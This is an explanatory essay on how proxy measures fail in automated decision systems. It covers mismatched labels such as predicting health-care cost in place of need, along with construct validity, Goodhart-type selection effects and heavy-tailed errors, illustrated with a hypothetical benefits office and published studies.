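# How proxies fail in automated decision systems, and the case for oversight by the people affected

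## What automated decision systems measure, and why they use stand-ins

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people through a score, ranking or classification. American judges consult risk scores when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60 percent of the US population lives in places where courts use these scores. Hospitals use automated decision systems to spot sepsis early, universities to find students who may drop out, lenders to judge loan applications, and public agencies to look for benefit fraud. The systems range from simple formulas with a few inputs to software that runs on large language models.

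The operator of a system is the agency or company that uses it and is accountable for its decisions. The affected people are the people it makes decisions about and anyone else who bears the consequences, such as the children of a parent who loses a benefit.

Most of these systems measure something other than what the operator cares about. Many health systems reserve places in special care programs for the patients with the greatest medical need. Liu and colleagues describe how widely used software helps fill those places by predicting how much money each patient will cost. Medical need is the goal, the outcome the decision should serve. Cost is the proxy, the measurable quantity the operator uses in its place. In formulas, the goal is G and the proxy is M.

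### From a goal to a decision

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims and has the staff to check 100. It wants to find overpayments without harming people who are entitled to their money. Nobody can tell from a claim form whether the claim involves an overpayment, so analysts train a scoring model on past cases that caseworkers recorded as fraud, rank all the claims by score, and send the top 100 to inspectors.

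Somebody first has to choose what to predict, which researchers call problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants creditworthy customers and predicts the probability that an applicant will miss a payment. A goal seldom has one right translation into something to predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas describe a data science team at a company they call CarCorp, which supplied car dealers with leads (possible buyers). The business side wanted leads of better "quality". The team first planned to predict dealers' decisions about leads but had too little data, so it ended up sorting people by whether their credit score was above or below 500. Passi and Barocas call this a "negotiated translation".

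*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. They cared about validity, meaning whether the thing they predicted matched the thing they wanted to know, but also about how well they could predict it, how simple it was, what it cost, and whether it would carry over to other sites. They often compromised on validity. One would drop any model that scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of how well it ranked cases (0.5 is chance), and validity has no comparable single number. Another, who set out to predict complications of diabetes, switched from a heart outcome to a kidney outcome because the heart condition had proved hard to predict. That project only demonstrated a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about a tool for the clinic. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how common such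 switches are, but they show how the available data can lead people to predict something other than what they wanted to know.

Next the analysts collect labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. People usually made these records for some other purpose. Hospitals, for example, collect much of their data to support insurance billing, so Liu and colleagues see the prediction of cost more as a natural consequence of how institutions generate data than as a naive mistake. People roughly agree on which emails are spam, but they agree much less on who is a good employee. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who settles for "rarely late", a choice another employer might not make. The benefits office uses the label "a caseworker recorded fraud", although its goal concerns overpayment and harm.

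Labels also reflect earlier decisions. Suppose child-welfare staff want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do not intervene. Their records include both children whose families got help, which may have prevented harm, and children whose families did not. Staff want E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a case with known features X. A model trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], where Y is the recorded outcome, which may depend on whether earlier staff intervened. Under suitable conditions, training the model only on cases where staff did not intervene solves this problem.

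Analysts now hand some of this work to language models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would make that repair when asked to write the prediction code. Without a hint in the prompt, the six older models never made it in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, while the five newer ones made it in 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of healthcare responses. In an employment task, the rates were 20 percent for the older models and 78 percent for the newer ones. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99 or 100 percent, so the models could write the right code but mostly failed to pick the right target. A human analyst may not catch this mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts selected the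 outcome measure that the experimenters had randomly instructed their AI agent to favor.

Then comes training. For a claim with features x, such as household size and past earnings, the software estimates

M(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

where Y = 1 means that the claim carries the fraud label. Training needs a single number to push up or down. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes that number as a proxy for an abstract goal. An office with two aims must therefore fold both into one figure or leave one out, and this office has left out harm to entitled claimants.

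The analysts also test the finished score against the label because they have nothing else to test it against. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes this common practice. Developers cannot observe the ideal target, so they select a reasonable proxy and treat it as if it were the target. High accuracy on such a test shows that the score predicts the benefits office's own records, but as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) states explicitly, it does not establish that the model validly predicts the real outcome.

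The office must also set a threshold, c, and it checks a claim when M(x) ≥ c. A threshold can come from a judgment about errors, such as how many needless checks are acceptable to catch one overpayment, or from the budget. Here the budget allows 100 checks, so c is set to select the 100 highest-scoring claims, which are the top 1 percent. If the office doubled its inspectors, c would fall and another 100 people would face a check, though nothing about their claims had changed. Nobody at the office has decided how much suspicion justifies a check, and the threshold stands in for that decision.

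Last, the office chooses an action, which the score does not determine. Some courts use the same pretrial prediction to decide who stays in jail and who gets supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring in one city and a counselor in another. Liu and colleagues contrast two rules for choosing cases. An operator can pick the people at highest risk without intervention, which is E[Y(0) | X] again, or the people for whom intervention changes the outcome most, which is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], with Y(1) the outcome under intervention. The two rules can select different people. An operator who acts on a high risk score is using risk as a stand-in for the benefit of acting. In the benefits office, a "check" might be a phone call or a stop on payments, and the harm to an entitled claimant depends heavily on which it is.

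### Why operators cannot do without proxies

The office could in principle drop the score and audit all 10,000 claims, but this would take a hundred times its present capacity and put every entitled claimant through a check. The inspectors' findings could still be wrong. Better measurement also often burdens the people being measured. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built a mathematics tutoring platform and had few proper test scores to work with, but did not want more because testing takes time from a crowded school calendar.

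Other goals are hard to measure whatever the budget. Nobody can directly observe "creditworthiness" or "medical need", or what would have happened to a family if staff had decided differently. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds that some outcomes arrive too late to be useful and that some goals are unclear or in conflict, as when members of a committee want different things. The benefits office faces a mild conflict of this kind. Past some point, it can catch more overpayments only by troubling more people who did nothing wrong, and any ranking of claims implicitly weighs one against the other, whether or not anyone has stated how.

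Agencies would use proxies even without software. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a predictive model, which is usually to rely on staff discretion or fixed priority categories. In housing assistance, those categories reflect a loose mix of ideas about who deserves help, who has local ties and who is ill. A caseworker who checks new claimants first, assuming they make more mistakes, is also using a proxy. Systems should therefore be judged by how closely their proxies match the goal, and by how that match changes once an institution bases decisions on them, rather than by whether they use proxies at all.

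### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known remark on using a proxy as a target comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, as a manageable step towards their real aim of controlling inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The remark is easiest to find in his *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which covers British experience after 1971. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the remark's origin on a central-banking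 blog, describes it as "a humorous, throwaway line" with only limited empirical observation behind it.

Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern instead. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The American social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea before either of them. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in May 1974. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the likelier it will be to "distort and corrupt" the part of social life it should monitor. He counted these as two laws, and his police example shows why. Some jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the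 share of crimes solved. Officers could leave complaints unrecorded, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also help a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessions to old unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed. This undermined justice as well as the accuracy of the rate. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

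The three statements differ, though writers often treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship and doesn't explain why it fails. Manheim reads it as a point about inference, which breaks down when the rules of a system change. Campbell's is about people who exploit a metric, and it predicts damage to the work itself as well as to the number. Strathern's is the broadest and the least careful. It omits Goodhart's "will tend to" and, taken literally, rules out a measure that gets somewhat worse under pressure but remains useful, which is surely a common case. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) later applied Goodhart's idea to prediction software in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, which models people who alter the characteristics that an algorithm takes as input, at some loss to themselves.

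### Four Goodhart effects, and mismatch

None of these sayings specifies a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, supply several. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, with optimization as the cause; a weakening short of collapse belongs under the same name. In their simplest setting a decision-maker cares about G, can see only M, and accepts every case in which M reaches a threshold c. That is the rule of the benefits office. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together:

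- In regressional failure, selecting high proxy values also selects for the error in the proxy.
- In extremal failure, selection pushes cases into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- In causal failure, the operator's own action changes the relation between proxy and goal.
- In adversarial failure, people with aims of their own act on the proxy because they know or guess that the operator uses it.

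Their scheme does not cover a proxy that was already far from the goal when the analysts chose it, before anyone selected on it or reacted to it. This gap is a mismatch rather than a Goodhart effect, because optimization did not cause it. Manheim came closer to describing it in 2023, in a list of reasons for bad metrics that begins with the difficulty of finding suitable data and the warning that "easy to measure is rarely the same as important". The benefits office could check for a mismatch today by taking a sample of old files and comparing "recorded as fraud" with what each claimant was really owed, whereas a Goodhart effect cannot begin until the office uses its ranking.

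## Proxies that were wrong from the start

A proxy can be wrong before anyone optimizes for it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a British example reported by Human Rights Watch. Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, depends on a claimant's monthly income. The system measured this by adding up the wages the claimant received over one month, counting from the date of the claim. If a claimant received monthly paychecks of £1,000 on March 30 and April 29, both could fall in the same counting period, and the system would set the May benefit as though the person earned £2,000 a month.

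This is a mismatch rather than a Goodhart effect, because the recorded income would be wrong even if the office never used it. Random error also makes a proxy differ from its goal, but it tends to cancel out. If someone measures a friend's height many times with a good ruler, the readings scatter around the true height and their average approaches it. Random error does little harm unless an office selects only the highest readings. Repeating a measurement doesn't help when it measures the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach imagine a designer who sets the height of a kitchen counter by the client's standing height. If the client uses a wheelchair, even a perfect measurement can produce a counter they cannot use.

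### Construct validity

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly. They call such a thing a construct and the chosen way of measuring it an operationalization. A teacher's effectiveness is a construct, and so is a defendant's risk of reoffending. A proxy is a simple operationalization. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary to measure an employee's quality.

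Construct validity is the degree to which measurements capture the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

- Face validity: do the measurements look plausible?
- Content validity: does the measure cover everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing else? Arrest records leave out crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other, sound measures of the same thing? Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score from a model based on test results, despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents.
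- Discriminant validity: does it vary with things it should have nothing to do with?
- Predictive validity: does it predict related outcomes that did not go into it?
- Hypothesis validity: does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? Poorer people tend to have worse health, but a measure of status that uses only income would count many healthy students from wealthy families as poor.
- Consequential validity: what happens to people when somebody uses the measure?

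A measure can do well on some tests of validity and badly on others. Agreement with other measures is weak evidence of validity when they all share a fault. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree well with any other score built on arrests, but neither would be a sound measure of crime.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) turns these ideas into questions an agency can ask about the inputs, outcome and population of a predictive system it is considering. Inputs may have no plausible link to the outcome, as when developers try to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The recorded outcome may differ from the one people care about. The people in the data may also differ from the people the system will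 judge. In New York, for example, a model can have equal error rates across groups among people the police stopped but unequal rates among all residents.

To find gaps between the outcome an agency cares about and the one it records, Coston and colleagues suggest that the agency ask what it would want to know from an oracle that could answer anything about the future, then compare that with its records. A child welfare agency might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its records may show whether anyone reported the family again within six months. But people report some families where there is no harm and fail to report some where there is, and they are more likely to report poor families and families of color regardless of the actual risk. The records may also show which children the agency later removed from home, but only among families it had investigated.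 Coston and colleagues wrote this example themselves to illustrate the method, and they present the questions as a sketch that still needs work with agencies and the public.

They also argue that validity has to come before fairness. If a court wants to predict crimes but the score predicts arrests, equalizing its error rates across racial groups only equalizes the errors in predicting arrests.

### A health score that predicted cost

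*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one of the products that choose patients for special care programs by predicting cost. These programs give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, but they are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

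The team worked with a large academic hospital and had unusually full access to the software's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later health. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Each year the software used the previous year's insurance claims, without any information on race, to predict each patient's total medical spending. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

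Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anemia at equal scores. Earlier medical studies suggest that the difference in diabetes severity alone would lead to a difference in mortality of about 30 percent.

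To see what this meant for enrollment, the team ran a simulation. They took the White patient just above the cutoff and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the coming year, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5 percent shows how far the score was off, and a better score might not reach it.

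In a separate experiment, the team tested the effect of changing the label. They trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of this group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

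The software's maker then repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and kept the rest of the design. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This was a trial on the maker's data, and the two teams hoped to put an improved version into later products. Six years later, Liu and colleagues still described tools that predict cost as widely deployed.

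Doctors could have corrected the score, since they decided on many of the referred patients, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the program. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each band of scores as it did, but chosen them at random, the share would have been 18.3 percent. If it had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

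The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. Patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could understate Black patients' needs, and the true gap could be larger. The laboratory results make it unlikely that the gap comes only from how doctors record illness. All these figures also measure need as a proxy for benefit, although the hospital wanted to enroll the patients who would benefit most.

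### Why a more accurate score would not have helped

Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but cost depends on the care people get as well as the care they need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes the gap to unequal access, which makes White people more likely to seek treatment than equally sick people from racial minorities. Even patients with insurance may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or find child care.

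What happens once a patient reaches a doctor probably matters too. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up much more of the preventive care the doctor recommended. Obermeyer and colleagues also mention research on distrust of the health system and on how doctors judge Black patients' pain, but they could not tell from their own data how much each cause contributed.

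A simple model shows why better prediction does not remove the problem. Let H be a patient's need and C the cost of their care, with

C = kH,

where k is the amount of spending that each unit of need leads to. Suppose k is $1,000 for White patients and $800 for Black patients, and suppose the software predicts cost perfectly. A White patient with a score of $8,000 then has 8 units of need, and a Black patient with the same score has 10. The prediction contains no error at all, so more data or a better algorithm cannot close the gap.

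For the same reason, the product passed the usual test for bias, which is whether a score is well calibrated across groups. A score is well calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. When the outcome was cost, the score's own label, this was roughly true. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

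Researchers often make the same assumption in the laboratory. *Ground(less) Truth* reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of algorithms. Of these, 66 were designed as if the label were identical to the outcome that mattered.

One alternative is to train a model on one outcome and test it on several others that experts consider relevant, a method that *Ground(less) Truth* calls outcome cross-validation. It would have helped here only if the analyst had also compared racial groups. The top 3 percent of patients by predicted cost had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions in the test data, while the top 3 percent by predicted conditions had 14.8 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the three new models reasonably good at predicting all three outcomes, so an analyst who saw only the overall figures might well have kept the cost label. Yet the share of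 Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from one model to another.

An easier check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and other researchers proposed for child-welfare software. Reviewers suppose that a system predicts its label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. If the label is cost, people who need care but do not get it would still receive low scores. Anyone who knew that Black patients often get less care could have reached this conclusion before the software existed, although only data could show how large the effect was.

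### Label errors that follow past decisions

In the care program, the error in the label varied with race. It can also vary with what an agency did to people in the past. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) models this with two error rates for each past treatment. The false positive rate, α, is the share of people without the real outcome whose record says that they had it. The false negative rate, β, is the share of people with the real outcome whose record misses it. If p is the true rate of the outcome, the recorded rate is

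r = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Suppose the benefits office that ranks claims for possible fraud receives claims from three neighborhoods, A, B, and C. In the past, caseworkers checked claims from A closely and those from B and C lightly. Close checks find most overpayments but also produce more false accusations. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Neighborhood | Past checks | True overpayments per 1,000 claims | α | β | Fraud records per 1,000 claims |
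|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Close | 100 | 5% | 20% | 80 correct + 45 false = 125 |
| B | Light | 100 | 1% | 70% | 30 correct + 9 false = 39 |
| C | Light | 200 | 1% | 70% | 60 correct + 8 false = 68 |

A and B have the same true rate, but A has more than three times as many fraud records. C has twice as many overpayments as A but about half as many fraud records. A model that learned these records perfectly would send inspectors to A first, and it would score as accurate when tested on more records of the same kind.

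If the office knew the error rates, it could recover the true rate from

p = (r − α) / (1 − α − β),

as long as α and β add up to less than 1. For C, this gives (0.068 − 0.01) / 0.29 = 0.2, or 200 overpayments per 1,000 claims. But the fraud records do not contain the error rates. The office would have to audit a random sample of old claims from each neighborhood, including claims that nobody had flagged. The paper's model also assumes that everyone who received the same treatment faces the same error rates. If caseworkers judged immigrants more harshly than other claimants during close checks, the office would need separate rates for immigrants and a larger audit.

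Some records have no label at all. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that courts can observe rearrest before trial only for defendants a judge released. If judges rarely released people from a certain group, a model has few outcomes to learn from and may predict badly for that group. The records can also omit the reason for a decision. A social worker may have investigated a family because of something a caller said on the phone that was never entered in the database. If what the caller said also bears on the child's risk, the usual statistical corrections cannot fully separate the effect of the investigation from the danger that prompted it.

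These distortions are mismatches when they come from decisions people made before the system existed. Once the system's own decisions start to change how the records relate to the goal, there is also a causal failure.

### Is mismatch a form of Goodhart's law?

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition excludes mismatch, because optimization does not cause it. The care program fits this view, since cost would have been a poor measure for comparing the needs of Black and White patients even if no hospital had ever ranked patients by it. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

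*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper by Neth, gives grounds for the opposite answer, though it does not discuss mismatch by name. Neth uses "proxy failure" for cases in which maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and traces it to what the proxy leaves out. In the model, which comes from earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the value of a situation depends on n features, but the proxy covers only k of them (k < n). Resources are limited, every feature uses some, and no feature can fall below a certain floor.

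Under these conditions, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature down to its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the optimizer could cut it, spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy covers, and raise the proxy further. Whether this does harm depends on how much the omitted features matter. Neth shows that the result is worse than the starting point if at least one omitted feature starts above its floor and every possible situation with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting point.

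In one of Neth's examples, the true value is the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy is happiness alone. A planner who starts with 3 units of each ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. On this account, the proxy omits beauty from the start, and optimization turns that omission into a loss. Neth suggests that this can also explain why correlations disappear under optimization, the effect Manheim and Garrabrant describe. If so, mismatch and Goodhart effects would be an early and a late stage of the same fault.

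This explains some failures well, but not the care program's. Cost leaves out parts of medical need, and it also reflects how easily a patient gets care, which is not part of need. Neth's main theorem can cover a proxy that merely correlates with the goal, but the basic model has no probabilities and so cannot express how strong the correlation is. The theorem also concerns long-run results under sustained pressure, and an omission does not always lead to a loss. In the same example, a planner who starts with 2 units of each gains slightly, from a total of 4 to about 4.25. The cost label, however, did harm under modest pressure. In the simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, swapping patients until they were equally sick raised the share of Black patients at every cutoff above the median.

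The choice between the two views affects what an operator should do. Neth considers optimizing the proxy until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This makes sense for a proxy that is "locally valid", meaning that it rises with the goal at first, and it requires somebody to notice when the goal starts to suffer. It would not have fixed the cost label. If the hospital had identified the top 10 percent of patients instead of the top 3 percent, more people would have got help, but Black patients at the new cutoff would still have been sicker than White patients with the same score. The operator needed a different label, and in the trial with the maker's data, changing only the label removed most of the measured gap. A new label is a less lasting remedy for a Goodhart effect, because the pressure that spoiled the old proxy then falls on the new one. It therefore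 seems better to distinguish the two faults, even if some failures involve both.

Replacing a label also requires agreement on the goal. The maker of the health software had a reasonable defense for using total cost, since the programs exist partly to save money and patients with high future costs might offer the largest savings. But evidence that the programs mainly prevent medical crises, and increase spending on primary care and help at home, weakens this defense. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better label even for an insurer that cared only about savings. No dataset can settle whether a program should prevent expensive crises or help the sickest people, and in the experiment, choosing the second goal over the first raised the Black share of the top group from 21.0 to 26.7 percent. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of value,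 because those most affected cannot easily see a choice that appears only as mathematics.

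## Failure from selection alone

Suppose the benefits office has fixed its label, and its score now differs from the goal only by random error. The errors don't cancel out among the 100 highest-scoring claims, because a claim can rank that high either by being worth checking or by having a large error that raises its score, and the ranking cannot separate the two. This is called regressional failure, and it happens even if no claimant knows about the score and no inspector has acted on it.

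### How much of a high score is error

Write the score as

M = G + E,

where G is how much a check is really worth and E is the error. Measure both in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the average claim. Suppose that both follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. The variances add up, which gives M a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The top 1 percent of any normal distribution averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. The 100 selected claims therefore average 2.665 × 1.414 = 3.77 on the score.

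Since G and E have the same distribution, neither is the likelier source of a high total, and each supplies half of it on average:

E[G | M = m] = m/2.

The 100 claims average only 1.88 on the goal, which is half their score, and the other half is error. When the goal and the error are normally distributed, the goal's share of a high score is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)). If the error had half the goal's standard deviation, the share would be 80 percent.

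| Claims selected | Average score | Average on the goal | Correlation of score and goal within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 1,000 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 100 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 10 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect, because no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also the mildest. Randomly chosen claims would average 0 on the goal, so 1.88 is a large improvement. Even a claim that barely reaches the threshold has a 99 percent chance of being more worth checking than the average claim. If the office could see G directly, its best 100 claims would average 2.67. Selecting by score therefore achieves 71 percent of the possible gain, although only about 27 of the 100 selected claims belong to the true top 100.

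The main harm is that the office expects too much. A manager who believes the 3.77 expects twice the benefit that the checks will bring, and may hire inspectors on that basis. Halving every score corrects the forecast without changing the ranking.

The ranking itself goes wrong when some people's scores contain more error than others'. Suppose half the claims come from people with irregular work, the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and the two halves are otherwise equally worth checking. About 97 of the 100 checks then fall on people with irregular work, and the selected claims average only about 1.1 on the goal. The office could allow for this by dividing the scores of people with steady work by 2 and those of people with irregular work by 5. The average would rise to about 1.7, but about 97 of the 100 checks would then fall on people with steady work.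 The office would have to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies checking one group so much more when neither deserves more suspicion.

### When ordinary regression looks like success

People an agency selects for an extreme value on some measure tend to be closer to average later, whatever the agency does. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers in New Jersey used hospital records to find patients who used care very heavily, then sent nurses, social workers and community health workers to help them after they left the hospital. The program became a national model. Early evidence for it included a comparison of 36 patients' spending before and after they took part.

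Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the program or to usual care. In the six months after enrollment, hospital admissions fell by 38 percentage points in the program group and by a similar amount in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3 percent of the program's patients were readmitted, against 61.7 percent of the control group. The trial could have missed a reduction of up to about six points, but it would have detected one near 38.

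The problem was already visible in the patients' earlier records. They had averaged 1.75 admissions in the six months before the hospital stay at which they enrolled, but only 0.74 in the six months before that, so the program had reached many of them during an unusually bad spell. Finkelstein told MIT News that health programs tend to step in "at a time of unusually poor health or unusually high cost", so this problem is almost built into their design.

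Hospital use was still an informative proxy. Adults in Camden as a whole averaged fewer than 0.1 admissions in six months, so the selected patients were much sicker than most. But their recent use overstated how much care they would later need. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it checked its 100 highest-scoring claims, saw their scores fall the next year and credited the inspectors with the drop. To learn what the checks achieved, it would have to leave some high-scoring claims, chosen at random, unchecked.

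### Errors with heavy tails

In the table, stricter selection always brings more of the goal, but this result depends on how the errors are distributed. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Under a normal distribution, an error of five standard deviations almost never occurs. Huge errors are more common under a power law, where doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor. Clerks who sometimes add two zeros to an income figure could produce this heavier tail.

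In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how the correlation between M and G among the top scores changes as selection becomes stricter, for M = G + E with independent error. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly, as the last column of the table suggests. They call this case weak. When the error follows a power law and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the correlation turns negative, so a higher score among the top scores tends to go with a lower value on the goal. They call this case strong.

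Suppose the score is the goal plus an error, where the goal lies between 0 and 1 and errors become eight times rarer each time their size doubles. Errors above a large value then average 1.5 times that value. If the threshold is 10, a case with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. Such errors average 13.5, which gives an average score of 14.5. A case with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 15, as does the score. Cases with a goal of 0 are therefore less likely to pass, but those that do have higher scores on average.

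As the threshold rises in a setting like this, the average goal value of the selected cases first rises and then falls back towards the average of a random draw. It cannot fall below that average while the error is independent, because cases with a higher goal value are always more likely to pass the threshold. "Harmful" therefore means that strict selection does worse than moderate selection, though still no worse than a lottery.

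El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selectivity from this setting. If ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That share is about half of all cases with a correlation of 0.9, and 14 percent with 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any score that an agency uses could reach.

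The limit is far too strict for other kinds of error. With ρ = 0.71 and normal error, it would rule out any selection by the benefits office, yet selecting the top 1 percent gave the office most of the possible gain. Even a heavy tail may matter only when selection is stricter than any office uses. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, the strong effect appears only around the top one in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scores approaches 1 and selection works better the stricter it gets. To find out which case applies, an operator has to audit some of its highest scores, because ordinary cases contain little information about the tail.

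Some evidence suggests that top performers can be worse than those just below them. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American music charts from 1980 to 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single reached only about 40th to 45th place on average, and acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects. Liu and Tsay favor the explanation that popularity brings more popularity, which multiplies the effect of early luck. But when they surveyed academics about the impact of research papers, the dip came among moderately highly cited papers, not the most cited ones. A company that hires by past sales may face a similar dip, but it would need its own data to find out where.

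### Errors that depend on the goal

Real errors are often not independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and change the meaning of the terms. They look at what happens to the goal itself as selection on the proxy becomes ever stricter:

- Benign: the correlation fades, but the average goal still rises to its maximum.
- Weak: the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
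- Strong: the average goal sinks to its minimum.

The normal case was called "weak" in 2024 and "benign" in 2025. "Benign" is the better name for a table in which the goal keeps rising.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this case stays benign when goal and error are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance (positive when they tend to rise together), then for a high threshold m

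E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

For a fixed threshold, a positive c usually lowers the result, because error makes up more of each high score. If an office instead makes a fixed number of checks, a positive c can raise the result. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the 1 percent of claims with the highest scores average 2.38 on the goal if c = 0, 2.52 if c = 0.25 and 2.31 if c = −0.25. An error that grows with the goal exaggerates the scores of the worst claims, but it also spreads the scores out and makes their order more reliable.

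Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous when they depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors come mostly with low values of the goal. As selection tightens, the average value of the goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, so they are worse on average than cases drawn at random. If the most careful claimants report every shift they work, and each report adds an apparent discrepancy to their file, the highest scores could belong to the people who owe the least.

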